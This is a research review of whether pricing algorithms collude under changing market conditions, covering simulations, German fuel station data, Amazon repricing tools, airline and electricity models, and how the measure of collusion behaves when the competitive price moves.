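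In one set of Cho and Williams's simulations, two firms that each estimated how the rival's price moved with their own earned an average of 0.680 per period, compared with 0.591 under competition and 0.833 at the monopoly price (a Δ of about 0.36). Firms that assumed the rival's price didn't depend on theirs stayed near the competitive outcome. Cho and Williams also let each firm decide how much to trust each view, based on the profits each would have earned. Both firms ended up relying almost entirely on the mistaken view that the rival's price depended on theirs.

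### What the disturbances do

Small random disturbances are worse for customers than either large ones or none. Without any disturbances, two firms that began at the competitive price would stay there, because they would see no sign that their prices were linked. Some randomness is needed to start a spell of high prices, but Cho and Williams found that spells become more likely as the disturbances get smaller. Firms learn that they don't influence each other by seeing their prices move independently. When those movements are tiny, the firms have little evidence of their independence, and a short run of coincidences is enough to outweigh it.

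How often the spells occur also depends on how quickly the firms forget old data. If a firm gives equal weight to all its past data, each new observation counts for less than the one before, the spells become rarer and prices converge to the competitive level. If the newest observation always gets the same weight, such as 1 percent, the spells keep recurring. Cho and Williams note that a constant weight suits a firm that expects its rival's strategy to drift. Software designed for a changing market could therefore be more prone to these spells than software designed for a stable one.

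The model assumes that the disturbances are independent. Market-wide shocks could have a larger effect, because they make prices move together all the time rather than only by coincidence. If the disturbances to the two prices have a correlation of $r$, a firm that fits the same line would estimate a slope of $r$ on average, and both firms' beliefs would fit the data at a price of $1/(1.3-0.7r)$. With $r$ at 0.5, that price is 1.05, about a third of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. This calculation applies only if the firms fail to recognise the shared cause. A firm that could see a market-wide rise in costs might allow for it.

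The model is a limited counterexample. Demand never changes and the disturbances follow fixed probabilities, so the market is stationary. The firms use one particular way of learning, and the spells disappear as the number of firms grows. Because no firm punishes another, the supracompetitive prices are not collusion in the strict sense. Customers still pay them, however, and the claim that shocks help competition by hiding cheating doesn't apply, because no firm in this market is cheating.

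### What a worst-case claim would require

If a stable market is the worst case, then no change in demand, costs or rivals can lead to higher prices, whichever algorithms the firms use. One reliable counterexample would refute this. Cho and Williams provide one by comparing markets with and without random disturbances. Dou and colleagues provide another, in which traders' excess profits eventually rose as noise increased. In both cases, the high profits came mainly or entirely from mistaken learning.

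The worst-case claim has held up better for collusion in the strict sense. The closest counterexample comes from the 2019 version of Calvano and colleagues' entry test, in which a rival that entered and left at long intervals raised Δ slightly, but they found the opposite in the published version.

Whether a stable market is the worst case also depends on how harm is measured. Changing conditions might lower the average price but increase the share of time that prices spend near the monopoly level, or lower Δ while raising the competitive price. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that the harm depends both on whether algorithms can reach high prices and on how well those prices withstand continuing noise.

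The claim that stable markets favour collusion on average is much easier to defend. Most of the changes researchers have tested lowered Δ, and replacing a rival lowered it drastically until the algorithms relearned. But an average allows for exceptions. If nine kinds of change each lowered Δ by 0.10 and a tenth raised it by 0.20, change would lower Δ by 0.07 on average, yet Δ would still be higher under the tenth change than in a stable market. The average also depends on which changes researchers tested, and they have tested independent, market-wide shocks far more often than lasting shifts.

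The difference matters to anyone who uses a simulation to check pricing software before deployment. If a stable market were the worst case, software that priced competitively there would be safe everywhere. The firms in Cho and Williams's model would pass a test without random disturbances, but would start raising their prices together once disturbances occurred.

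## 2020 to 2026: evidence from fuel stations, online retail and other real markets

Researchers who study real markets rarely know which firms use pricing software or how it works. The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), looks at German fuel stations, whose wholesale costs change daily. Margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

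German fuel stations must report each price change to a public database within a minute, and websites and apps publish the new prices, so rivals can see them almost at once. Neighbouring stations also face similar wholesale prices, so they share most cost shocks. Collusion should be easier to sustain under these conditions than when shocks are hidden or specific to one firm.

### Finding the software in the prices

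Firms rarely disclose their pricing technology, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, so the researchers had to infer it from prices. A working-paper version of the main study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes the method and covers about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018, which includes the summer of 2017, when pricing software reportedly became widely available in Germany.

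For each station, the researchers found the week with the sharpest break in each of three measures: how many times a day it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters, more than half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017. The number of price changes rose from six a day to nine on average at stations where it shifted, and response times fell from 64 minutes to 54 at stations where those shifted.

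Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), write in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the version the journal accepted uses different markers. That later version drops the size of price changes and adds how strongly a station responds to crude oil prices and to local weather. It therefore identifies adopters partly by how they react to cost and demand shocks.

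Both methods can misclassify stations, and the researchers expect such errors to make the software's effect look smaller than it is. It is also unclear which companies supplied the software. A trade magazine reported that a Danish company, a2i, was selling its software in Germany, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there.

### Duopolies and local monopolies

Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so a simple comparison with other stations could be misleading. Assad and colleagues instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. They reasoned that a brand's head office supports new technology regardless of conditions at any one station.

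The result depends on this step, because a regression without it found a negligible effect on margins. The method would give a wrong estimate if the brands that promoted the software changed their pricing in other ways at the same time. Two checks support the method. Predicting adoption from local broadband gave similar or somewhat larger effects, and predicting it from an unrelated brand gave none. But the broadband data were too coarse to repeat the broadband check on duopolies.

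The table shows the 2021 estimates. The last column gives 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Stations or markets | Change in average margin (cents per litre) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Adopters with no rival in their postcode | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Adopters with rivals | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Duopolies, one station adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
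| Duopolies, both adopt | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Both adopt, first six months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Both adopt, months 7 to 12 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Both adopt, after a year | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

Duopolies without adopters had an average margin of 8.4 cents, so an extra 3.2 cents is a 38 percent increase. The range around that estimate is wide, from about 10 to 66 percent, because both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 duopolies.

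Other accounts of the research give different figures. A 2020 version by Assad, which used prices for another grade of petrol, put the increase at 28 percent. Clark and Ershov give almost 40 percent for markets with two or three stations. Ershov (2024) gave 30 percent in a talk with the same title. The abstract of the published article gives no percentage. All these figures fall well within the range for the 2021 estimate, so they don't necessarily conflict.

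The comparison with local monopolies was meant to test whether the software raised margins without collusion, by tracking costs or predicting demand better. If so, stations without rivals should benefit too. Their average margin didn't change significantly, but the estimate's range includes 0.9 cents, the increase for stations with rivals. The 2021 estimates therefore can't rule out an equal benefit for both groups, although Clark and Ershov report a much stronger effect for stations with rivals in the accepted version. The duopoly result is more persuasive, because a station with better forecasts should earn more whether or not its rival has the same software.

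### Did the stations' software learn to collude?

In duopolies where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, most of the increase appeared only after a year. The estimate for that later period is imprecise because most adopters switched in 2017 and the data end in 2018.

Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the software gradually learning to collude. They argue that if it had simply failed to learn to compete, margins would have been high from the start and might then have fallen. But mistaken learning can also raise prices after a delay, as it does in Cho and Williams's model.

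A year is also very little time for Q-learning. A station that reconsidered its price every five minutes would make about 105,000 decisions in a year, roughly a quarter of the shortest learning time in the 2020 experiments. The fuel software may have needed less time, since suppliers say that it trains on past data before it sets any prices. It may also use a method other than Q-learning, as the published description of a2i's algorithm mentions a neural network but no experimentation with prices.

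The researchers also found that when both stations had adopted, the chance that one would follow the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no similar change for price increases. In duopolies without adopters, the station that usually charged more undercut its rival on about 10 percent of days. Where both had adopted, this undercutting almost disappeared.

That pattern would fit a punishment strategy, but matching a price cut may simply be the most profitable response. The researchers also used fast responses as one sign of adoption, so their method may account for some of the change. A deviation test would be more informative, but the researchers did not control the stations' prices and had no sales data.

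Algorithms may also raise prices without punishment. MacKay (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, draws on a model developed with Zach Brown in which common features of pricing algorithms raise prices above competitive levels without collusion. In that model, prices are highest when one firm has much better pricing technology than the other. Assad and colleagues doubt that the model explains their results, because they found no increase in margins at stations that had not adopted algorithmic pricing but whose rival had.

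### What the fuel data say about changing costs

The best evidence on carry-over comes from the days when stations' margins were lowest. In duopolies without adopters, the 5th percentile of daily margins within a month averaged 5.5 cents. When both stations adopted, it rose by 3.6 cents to about 9.1, more than the other duopolies earned on an average day. If changes in wholesale prices had regularly set off price wars, even for two or three days a month, the lowest margins should have stayed low.

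Whatever kept margins high therefore seems to have persisted through ordinary changes in wholesale prices. This evidence concerns shared cost shocks in a market with public prices. The estimates average over all cost changes between 2016 and 2018, so they don't show what happened after an unusually large or lasting one. They don't isolate the effect of entry either, although the results held when the researchers left out markets where the number of stations changed.

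### Amazon: price cuts first, then resets

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff compared prices on Amazon before and after sellers began using automatic repricing tools. The sellers cut their prices by 16.9 percent, and market prices fell by 9.7 percent.

Companies that supply these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow, as they often did. When a seller adopted such a strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent. If this rise followed the earlier 9.7 percent fall in market prices for the same product, the two would almost cancel (0.903 × 1.114 = 1.006).

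The prices rise and fall like an Edgeworth cycle, but Musolff found that the data better fit a model in which sellers choose among ready-made strategies that then set their prices. That model predicts an average price at the monopoly level. Cycles are so far rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

A resetting strategy doesn't have to discover high prices by trial and error or relearn them after a shock. For example, a rule might undercut the cheapest rival by 1 percent until the price is 5 percent above cost, then raise it by 30 percent. If the cost rises from $10 to $12, the lower limit rises from $10.50 to $12.60 as soon as the seller enters the new cost. Simple rules may therefore cope with changing costs much better than the algorithms in most simulations, although Musolff's estimates measure the effect of adopting the tools, not of a change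 in costs.

The effect may also depend on how people shop. Another study of Amazon, Zhao's *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-Commerce Platforms*, found that algorithms can benefit customers who consider only a few products. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn’t Always Drive Prices Higher* reports that prices are higher when shoppers compare more. Zhao's study infers the use of algorithms from correlations between prices. Shared cost shocks also make prices move together, so volatile costs could produce the same correlations as pricing software.

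### Job adverts and markups

*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used job adverts as a sign of AI pricing adoption across the US economy. The researchers counted adverts that mentioned pricing and asked for skills such as machine learning. The share of pricing adverts asking for these skills rose from 0.12 percent in 2010 to 1.34 percent in early 2024. They then linked the adverts to the accounts of listed companies and compared each company's growth between 2010 and 2023.

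When the AI share of a company's pricing adverts rose by one percentage point, its markup (sales divided by the cost of goods sold) tended to grow 0.259 percent more. By that estimate, a company whose AI share rose from 0 to 10 percent might have a markup of 1.54 instead of 1.50. The relationship was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for differences between companies. When they split companies by size, it was significant only for medium-sized ones.

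This correlation isn't evidence of collusion. Adams and colleagues explain it with a model in which a monopolist, with no rivals to collude with, raises its markups by using AI to learn what customers will pay. Their measure also misses companies that buy pricing software from outside suppliers, as many fuel stations and online sellers do. And comparing 2010 with 2023 can't show how markups behaved during the pandemic or the energy price rises of 2022.

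The researchers did study one kind of shock directly, unexpected increases in interest rates. After these increases, the share prices of companies that had adopted AI pricing fell more than those of other companies. The researchers' explanation is that a company's profits depend more on demand when it uses AI pricing, but we can't tell from share prices what happened to its margins.

### When everyone's costs jump

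A more direct test would compare how sellers with and without pricing software respond to the same cost shock. In the standard logit market, if both sellers' costs rise from 1.0 to 1.2, competing sellers raise their prices by about 0.18, or 89 percent of the cost increase, while a perfect cartel raises its prices by about 0.06, or 29 percent. These percentages depend on the shape of demand, so a low figure alone wouldn't prove collusion. But a difference in these percentages between similar markets would be informative if the markets differed mainly in their use of pricing software.

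Germany cut fuel taxes from June to August 2022 by 29.5 cents per litre for petrol and about 14 cents for diesel, which gave researchers a cost shock to study. The research institute RWI compared prices in Germany and France and found that German stations passed on almost all of the cut at first but noticeably less over the next two months (Clean Energy Wire, *Gas station operators did not fully pass on Germany’s 2022 fuel rebates*). Von Waldow and Link (2024), in *Spatial Competition and Pass-Through of Fuel Taxes*, found that competition made stations respond more to the tax cut but less to the later increase.

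Neither analysis separates stations that use pricing software from those that don't, and Assad and colleagues' data end more than three years before the tax cut. None of this work shows whether the extra margins in duopolies with two adopters held, collapsed or widened in 2022. The field studies of Amazon and of job adverts don't estimate how algorithmic sellers passed on energy costs, taxes or tariffs. Researchers could use the public fuel price database to compare adopters with other stations if they identified adopters before the shock.

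### One program for several rivals

The simulations mostly concern separate algorithms that learn on their own, but competing firms may also buy the same software. Clark and Ershov warn that this software could coordinate the firms' prices by using data from each firm to advise the others. By 2023, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 US lawsuits against RealPage, claiming that its pricing software helped landlords coordinate on higher rents. Plaintiffs in another suit made similar claims about Las Vegas hotels that used a program called Rainmaker.

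Software that pools rivals' data could avoid many of the problems that shocks cause for separate algorithms. If two landlords both lost tenants, a shared program that had data on both landlords' rents and vacancies could check whether demand had fallen or one of them had secretly offered a discount. It could also change both rents at once when conditions changed. High rents under such a program would be weak evidence on whether independent algorithms can collude in a changing market.

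The German fuel data can't separate the effect of shared software from that of algorithms learning independently to collude, because the researchers don't know whether neighbouring adopters bought the same software. They recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of the programs that fuel stations use. If most neighbouring adopters shared a supplier, common software might explain more of the rise in margins than independent learning does.

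## 2024 to 2026: visible demand, limited stock and deadlines

Pricing software often has data on current demand and remaining stock. A hotel's program may detect that a trade fair has filled the city, and an airline's program tracks how many seats are left and how soon the plane leaves. Changes like these don't make a rival's price cut any harder to recognise, because both firms can see them before they set prices, but they do show a firm when undercutting would be most profitable.

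### Booms that the algorithms can see

Ye gave Q-learning programs this information in the boom-and-slump market described earlier. Demand in that market is 6 − p in slumps, when patient firms should charge 3, and 10 − p in booms, when they should charge 5.

The results changed considerably as Ye revised the paper. In an earlier 2025 version, patient algorithms tended to ignore demand. At a δ of 0.96, they charged a single price in 49 percent of sessions and earned 81 percent of the highest possible joint profit. In the November 2025 revision, the algorithms charged more in booms in 79 percent of sessions but earned only 72 percent of the maximum. With constant demand, they earned 85 percent in both versions.

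One difference between the versions is that the earlier algorithms were given the odds of each demand level, whereas the later ones didn't need them. The later design more closely resembles a firm that has to learn about its market from experience. But if changing the set-up can make rigid prices follow demand, we can't safely predict either pattern for real software.

These algorithms also gained very little by adjusting to demand. Two firms that always charged 4 would earn 94 percent of the maximum, so perfect adjustment could add only the remaining 6 percent. The algorithms that followed demand in the revised paper earned less than the ones that often ignored it in the earlier version.

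The fall from 85 to 72 percent is more likely to occur because the algorithms have more to learn. The temptation to undercut in booms is unlikely to explain it at such a high δ. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) uses the same two demand levels and 11 possible prices, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. When demand is hidden, an algorithm's table has a row for each pair of past prices, or 121 rows. When demand is visible, the table also records the current and previous demand levels, which makes 484 rows and 5,324 cells. The exploration schedule produces about 250,000 random prices per algorithm over a very long run, or roughly 190 for each cell of the small table and 47 for each cell of the large one.

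The coarse price list also lets firms earn some profit without colluding. If both charge 0.5, neither can gain by changing its price, because the only lower price is 0 and a higher one loses every customer. They would still earn 22 percent of the maximum. A result of 72 percent is far above that, but it should be compared with 22 percent, not zero.

### When the undercut pays

In the revised paper, the most tempting price cut was profitable about half the time. The earlier version reported that undercutting was profitable in 17 percent of sessions in slumps and 31 percent in booms. That difference fits Rotemberg and Saloner's reasoning that a cheater has more to gain when demand is high. But the revised figure means that many pairs of algorithms charged high prices without an effective punishment to deter undercutting, so their prices were supracompetitive but not collusive in the strict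 sense.

Less patient algorithms did learn to charge less in booms. In the revision, this countercyclical pattern was the most common one at a δ of about 0.57 to 0.70, compared with the theoretical range of 0.50 to 0.583. In the earlier version, the range was about 0.70 to 0.85.

Short punishments could account for much of this mismatch. The theoretical range assumes that one price cut ends collusion for good. If the firms instead earn nothing for two periods after a cut and then go back to their old prices, δ + δ² replaces δ/(1−δ) in the incentive condition. Countercyclical pricing is then the best the firms can do when that sum is between 1 and 1.4, so δ is between 0.62 and 0.78. With three periods of punishment, the range is 0.54 to 0.66. The range in Ye's revision lies between these two.

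The match may be partly luck, though. If every pair punished a cut with two periods of zero profit, undercutting would rarely be profitable at a δ of 0.96. Punishments in these sessions must have varied widely, and some pairs may not have punished cuts at all.

### What a data supplier should tell its customers

A third party supplies the demand information in these experiments and could withhold some of it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, worked out what such an intermediary would disclose to maximise the firms' collusive profit. Under the resulting policy, called upper censorship, the intermediary reports weak demand truthfully but lumps the stronger levels together, so that firms can't tell an exceptional boom from a moderately good period.

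With only two demand levels, the intermediary can get the same effect by reporting some slumps as booms. Suppose it does this for half of all slumps, and the firms know it. When they hear "boom", there is a two-thirds chance that demand is high, and their best joint price is about 4.33. Undercutting is less tempting than when a boom is certain, because demand may be low. The table shows how much each firm could earn per period under the classic theory.

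| What the firms learn before pricing | Profit at a δ of 0.55 | Profit at a δ of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| "Boom" in every boom and in half of slumps | 8.17 | 8.17 |
| The true state of demand | 5.79 | 8.50 |

At a δ of 0.55, the vague report beats both a truthful report and no report. It also harms customers, because when the intermediary reports a slump as a boom, the firms charge 4.33, well above the monopoly price of 3 for that level of demand. Sugaya and Wolitzky also found prices above the monopoly level in their general model, as well as price rigidity. In their model, the intermediary discloses more when demand is positively correlated over time.

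If the information reaches only one firm, the theory predicts that collusion becomes harder to sustain but no more profitable. The uninformed firm can't adjust its price to demand, so the best common price is still 4, which earns each firm 8 on average. But the informed firm can wait for a boom to cheat, when it would gain 12. Deterring it requires a δ of at least 0.6, compared with 0.5 if neither firm could see demand.

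Wang and Ye tested the three policies in the table on Q-learning algorithms, with δ set at every hundredth from 0.50 to 0.99. For upper censorship, they tried nine rates of truthful reporting and ran 1,000 sessions for each of the 450 combinations of rate and δ. As the theory predicts, the intermediary could do better with upper censorship than with the full truth. However, the comparison favored upper censorship, because the intermediary could pick the best of the nine rates for each δ.

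Compared with no information, full information about demand raised profits for impatient algorithms and lowered them for patient ones, the reverse of what was expected. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced linear demand with logit demand.

The difference in table size may explain the result for patient algorithms. Hiding demand shrinks the table to a quarter of its size, and knowing demand adds little profit. In the 2020 experiments, giving the algorithms a longer memory without more exploration also lowered their profits. But table size doesn't explain why impatient algorithms gained from seeing demand, which in theory should have made them compete. One way to test the table-size explanation would be to give the algorithms a meaningless signal, such as a coin toss, that enlarges the table just as much. If profits fell by the same amount, table size would be responsible.

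This weakens the earlier argument that firms which reprice often have a δ near 1 and should therefore profit from better forecasts. The argument holds for firms that calculate correctly, but Q-learning programs with limited exploration may do better without the forecast. Wang and Ye warn that a rule against sharing demand information could strengthen collusion between patient algorithms. That seems right for programs like theirs. A program that generalises from one demand level to another wouldn't need separate experience of each, so the extra information might not lower its profits as much.

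### Why a deadline should end collusion

Airlines, hotels and sellers of fresh food have a fixed amount to sell and a date after which it is worthless. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, adapted the standard logit market to this case, with two airlines selling seats on competing flights. The airlines set prices 20 times before the planes leave, then start again with full stock for the next flight.

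In theory, no collusion should survive here. In period 20, the last one, neither airline can be punished later for cutting its price, so both charge the competitive price whatever happened before. A price cut in period 19 therefore can't change what happens in period 20, so the airlines have no reason to keep prices high in period 19 either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first day of sales. Economists call this backward induction, and its conclusion doesn't depend on how long the season lasts.

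Learning programs have to discover by trial and error that a late price cut goes unpunished, rather than reasoning backwards from the end. Once both have learned to cut prices in period 20, a cut in period 19 becomes safe, but they need more experience to learn that, and more again to learn the same about period 18. Friedrich and colleagues argue that programs that explore mostly at random are unlikely to work all the way back to the start.

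Repeating the season also helps the programs keep prices high. Their inputs covered only the last prices and the stock and time remaining in the current season, so they couldn't deliberately punish a rival in one season for undercutting in an earlier one. But their training carried over between seasons, and over many seasons two programs could adapt to each other until both charged high prices from the first day.

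### How much collusion the deadline left

The researchers used deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DQN is the neural-network version of Q-learning. PPO also uses neural networks, but it adjusts the chance of choosing each price directly, in small steps. The researchers trained 100 pairs of each kind, with DQN running for 50,000 seasons and PPO for 1,000.

Prices first fell to the competitive level, while both programs were still choosing many prices at random. As the randomness faded, their prices rose together and levelled off. The final score on a collusion index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN. The index resembles the profit gain Δ but is lower when one seller profits much more than the other.

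These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.85 of the 2020 experiment, because limited stock raises the competitive price. At the usual competitive price of 1.47, each airline could sell about 471 seats per period if it had them, but it has only 440. An airline that will run out of seats gains less from undercutting, so the competitive price rises to 1.69, while the monopoly price stays at 1.93. Competing airlines therefore already earn most of what a monopoly would. By a rough calculation, the profits behind a score of 0.43 would give a Δ of about 0.8 in the standard market, but here the high prices passengers pay would be due mostly to the scarcity of seats.

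Perfect collusion would also leave seats empty. At the monopoly price, each airline would sell about 365 seats per period, leaving 17 percent of its seats unsold.

Within a season, the DQN programs' prices rose slowly from the start, stayed high in the middle, and fell near the end as both programs undercut. The programs had learned to undercut late, when cheating goes unpunished, but hadn't learned to undercut earlier in anticipation of those late price cuts. Longer seasons led to more collusion, which fits the idea that punishment needs time to work, and smaller stocks led to less. Collusion survived when the researchers made the stocks unequal, or hid the rival's stock or the time left.

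Friedrich and colleagues think punishment kept prices up, because DQN programs responded to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, most strongly near the end of the season. In the deviation test, however, when the researchers forced one program to undercut in period 1 or period 9, its rival reacted only slightly. The program that undercut earned about as much over the season as it would have otherwise, and its rival lost 0.2 percent of its profit. The punishment therefore removed the gain from undercutting, but it was a weak deterrent because it caused the program that undercut almost no loss.

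As with Q-learning, training time matters. An airline that learned from a single daily flight would need 137 years to see 50,000 departures but less than three years to see 1,000. It could learn faster by pooling data from many routes, if they were similar enough. When each PPO program trained on many copies of the market in parallel, a common way to speed up training, its target became less stable and it settled on competitive prices.

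### Batteries, and high prices from poor exploration

Storage also links one period to the next. A battery owner buys electricity when it is cheap, usually at night, and sells it when it is expensive, usually in the evening. This daily pattern is predictable, but each unit that owners store raises the night price a little and lowers the evening price a little, which shrinks the price gap they profit from.

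Suppose the price is 20 + x at night and 60 − x in the evening, where x is the total amount stored. Ignoring losses, battery owners earn the gap between the two prices, 40 − 2x, on each unit. Two competing owners would store about 6.7 units each, leaving a gap of 13.3. If they colluded, they would store 5 units each, leaving their batteries partly unused to keep the gap at 20.

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin studied batteries run by learning algorithms in their 2023 article *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* They attributed the high profits to poor exploration. In Friedrich and colleagues' summary, algorithms lock in on supracompetitive prices early because they haven't explored enough alternatives, so the result depends on how their designers set them up. A battery program that stopped testing larger trades too soon would never learn that they are profitable.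 This resembles the learning error that Dou and colleagues found among traders in a noisy market, and it would not require punishment.

The explanation fits the airline experiment less well. Those programs learned to compete first and moved away from competition later, as their exploration declined, rather than getting stuck at high prices from the start. The decline in exploration could still have played a part, because programs that kept trying other prices might have found more chances to undercut. But failure to find the competitive price can't fully explain why programs that had already priced competitively stopped doing so.

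The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the algorithms are missing profitable moves, more exploration should lower prices, at some cost to the firms that explore. If the algorithms punish each other effectively, extra exploration during training might even help them collude, as it did in the 2020 market with three permanent sellers.

### Electricity when capacity runs short

In wholesale electricity markets, generators submit bids, an operator accepts the cheapest ones that will meet demand, and the price at each location depends on the last unit needed there. Customers hardly reduce their use when this price rises, so whether the generators compete at all can depend on the level of demand.

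Suppose two generators can each produce 100 units at a cost of 20 per unit, and the price is capped at 100. If demand is 90, either could supply everyone, so each has a strong reason to undercut the other. If demand is 150, a generator that bids the cap will still sell 50 units, because its rival can't produce enough. Without any collusion, it earns 4,000 and its rival earns 8,000 at the same price. A congested power line can have the same effect by cutting customers off from the cheaper generator.

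Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to separate collusion from high prices of this kind. They simulated a network with seven locations, four generators run by learning algorithms, and customers whose demand doesn't respond to price. Each algorithm received data on its own output and profit and on prices across the network, but not on its rivals' bids, so this is another market with imperfect monitoring. The researchers examined how demand, the tightness of the grid's limits and the spread of generators' costs affected the likelihood of collusion.

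They judged the outcome by behaviour as well as profit, using three tests:

- **Punishment.** After training, one generator switches to whatever bid would earn it the most right away, given its rivals' latest bids, and keeps doing so. The test looks for rivals that lower their bids at first, reducing the cheater's profit, and later return to their old bids.
- **Short sight.** The researchers train the algorithms again with a very low discount factor and much less memory. If the high prices depended on the threat of punishment, they should fall.
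- **Temptation.** Starting from the learned bids, the generators take turns switching to their most profitable immediate bid. The first to switch should gain to begin with and end up worse off than before.

In some markets, the algorithms kept profits above the competitive level and their behaviour supported a finding of collusion. In others, profits were high but the tests didn't clearly indicate collusion. A study that looked only at profits would have counted all of these markets as collusive.

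The temptation test proves the least, because almost any outcome with profits above the competitive level would pass it. If the algorithms had only failed to learn to compete, the first generator to find a better bid would still gain, and all of them would still lose once everyone competed. Dou and colleagues' noisy traders, who never punished anyone, would probably have passed. The short-sight test is more informative, but it changes patience and memory together, and a program with less memory may price differently because it has less information. The punishment test comes closest to testing for collusion as defined here, particularly because the cheater keeps cheating instead of stopping after one period. But a rival that lowers its bid in response may only be protecting its own sales.

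### A known ending and a sudden one

In theory, a fixed deadline undermines collusion because firms know when punishment will no longer be possible, while an uncertain deadline can allow collusion to continue, even if the market lasts equally long on average. Suppose the two airlines had no departure date, but the market had a 5 percent chance of closing permanently after each period. It would last 20 periods on average, like the season in the simulation. The firms could never foresee the last period, so the threat of punishment would always have some deterrent effect. A firm that didn't otherwise discount the future would behave as if δ were 0.95, which is more than enough for collusion in the standard market.

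It is harder to say whether predictable demand helps. It should raise the profits of patient firms, but it lowered those of patient Q-learning algorithms. In training, the algorithms encountered visible demand, falling stock and an approaching deadline thousands of times each, with the same odds or on the same schedule.

The information that algorithms use could matter in an unexpected way if they faced a change they had never encountered. Suppose demand in the boom-and-slump market suddenly fell to 4 − p for good. An algorithm that sees demand would have no row in its table for the new level, so it couldn't use its old prices and punishments and would have to learn new ones. An algorithm that doesn't see demand would look up last period's prices as usual. If it had been charging 4, it would sell nothing, and it would keep charging 4 until enough bad results had pushed that price's entry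 below the others in its row.

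## 2025 to 2026: persistent shocks and the measurement of collusion when the competitive price moves

In December 2025, Sravon and colleagues tested persistent firm-specific shocks, which the 2020 experiments had left out. In their harshest setting, the profit gain Δ of two Q-learning sellers fell from 0.36 to −2.99. It fell because the competitive price rose from 1.47 to 1.91, while the sellers' average price rose only from 1.63 to 1.66. The drop in Δ looks like a complete collapse of collusion even though the sellers' average price went up slightly.

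### Four algorithms and three kinds of demand

Each market had two sellers, each using one of four pricing methods. Q-learning and double DQN choose from 15 prices. Double DQN is a version of deep Q-networks that corrects their tendency to overestimate values. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) also uses neural networks but can charge any price between 0 and 2. Particle swarm optimisation (PSO), a simpler search method, tries ten candidate prices against the rival's current price and moves them towards those that have earned the most.

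The researchers ran these methods under three models of demand: the standard logit model, the Hotelling model and a linear model. In the Hotelling model, the sellers stand at opposite ends of a street and customers weigh price against distance. In the linear model, a seller's sales fall by a fixed amount for each unit increase in its price.

The shocks were hidden and followed the persistent rule given earlier, in which each shock is a share ρ of the previous one plus fresh noise with standard deviation σ. The shocks themselves have a standard deviation of σ/√(1−ρ²), so greater persistence makes them larger as well as longer-lasting. With ρ at 0.9 and σ at 0.3, for example, this is 0.3/√0.19, or about 0.69.

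The table shows the results for two Q-learning sellers with logit demand. The "typical size" column follows from ρ and σ.

| Shocks | ρ | σ | Typical size | Competitive price | Average price charged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 1.47 | 1.63 | 0.36 |
| Small and slow | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 1.54 | 1.64 | 0.18 |
| Large and brief | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.80 | 1.65 | −1.68 |
| Large and slow | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 1.91 | 1.66 | −2.99 |

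### Why the competitive price rose

In the logit market, a shock of 0.69 in a seller's favour attracts as many customers as a price cut of 0.69 would. If both sellers charge the same price, the favoured one gets about 16 times as many customers as its rival. In most periods of the harshest setting, one seller is so far ahead that a small price cut by either would change few customers' choices. Price cuts therefore attract fewer customers on average, so competing sellers charge more.

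The large rise in the competitive price comes from the shocks being firm-specific. Sravon and colleagues instead attribute it to the shocks raising average demand at any given price, but that argument would apply equally to market-wide shocks, which hit both sellers together. With market-wide shocks, neither seller could have more than half the customers at equal prices, and the logit formula then keeps the competitive price below 1.50. The random-demand test of 2020 was much less exposed to this problem because its shocks were market-wide. Even the largest would have moved the competitive price by less than 0.01.

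The shocks also distort Δ by shrinking the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. By a rough calculation from the paper's settings, competitive profit in the harshest case rises from 0.223 to about 0.35, while monopoly profit rises only from 0.337 to about 0.37. This gap is the denominator of Δ, and it falls from 0.114 to about 0.025, so the same shortfall in profit lowers Δ more than four times as much. A Δ of −2.99 in this case means a profit of about 0.28 per period, slightly more than the roughly 0.26 the same algorithms earned without shocks.

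The sellers' prices and profits both appear to have risen slightly. The seller's price was 13 percent below the competitive benchmark, and its profit was about 20 percent below. The paper describes profits as 299 percent below the benchmark, which would mean a loss, but a seller that charges 1.66 for something that costs 1 can't make a loss.

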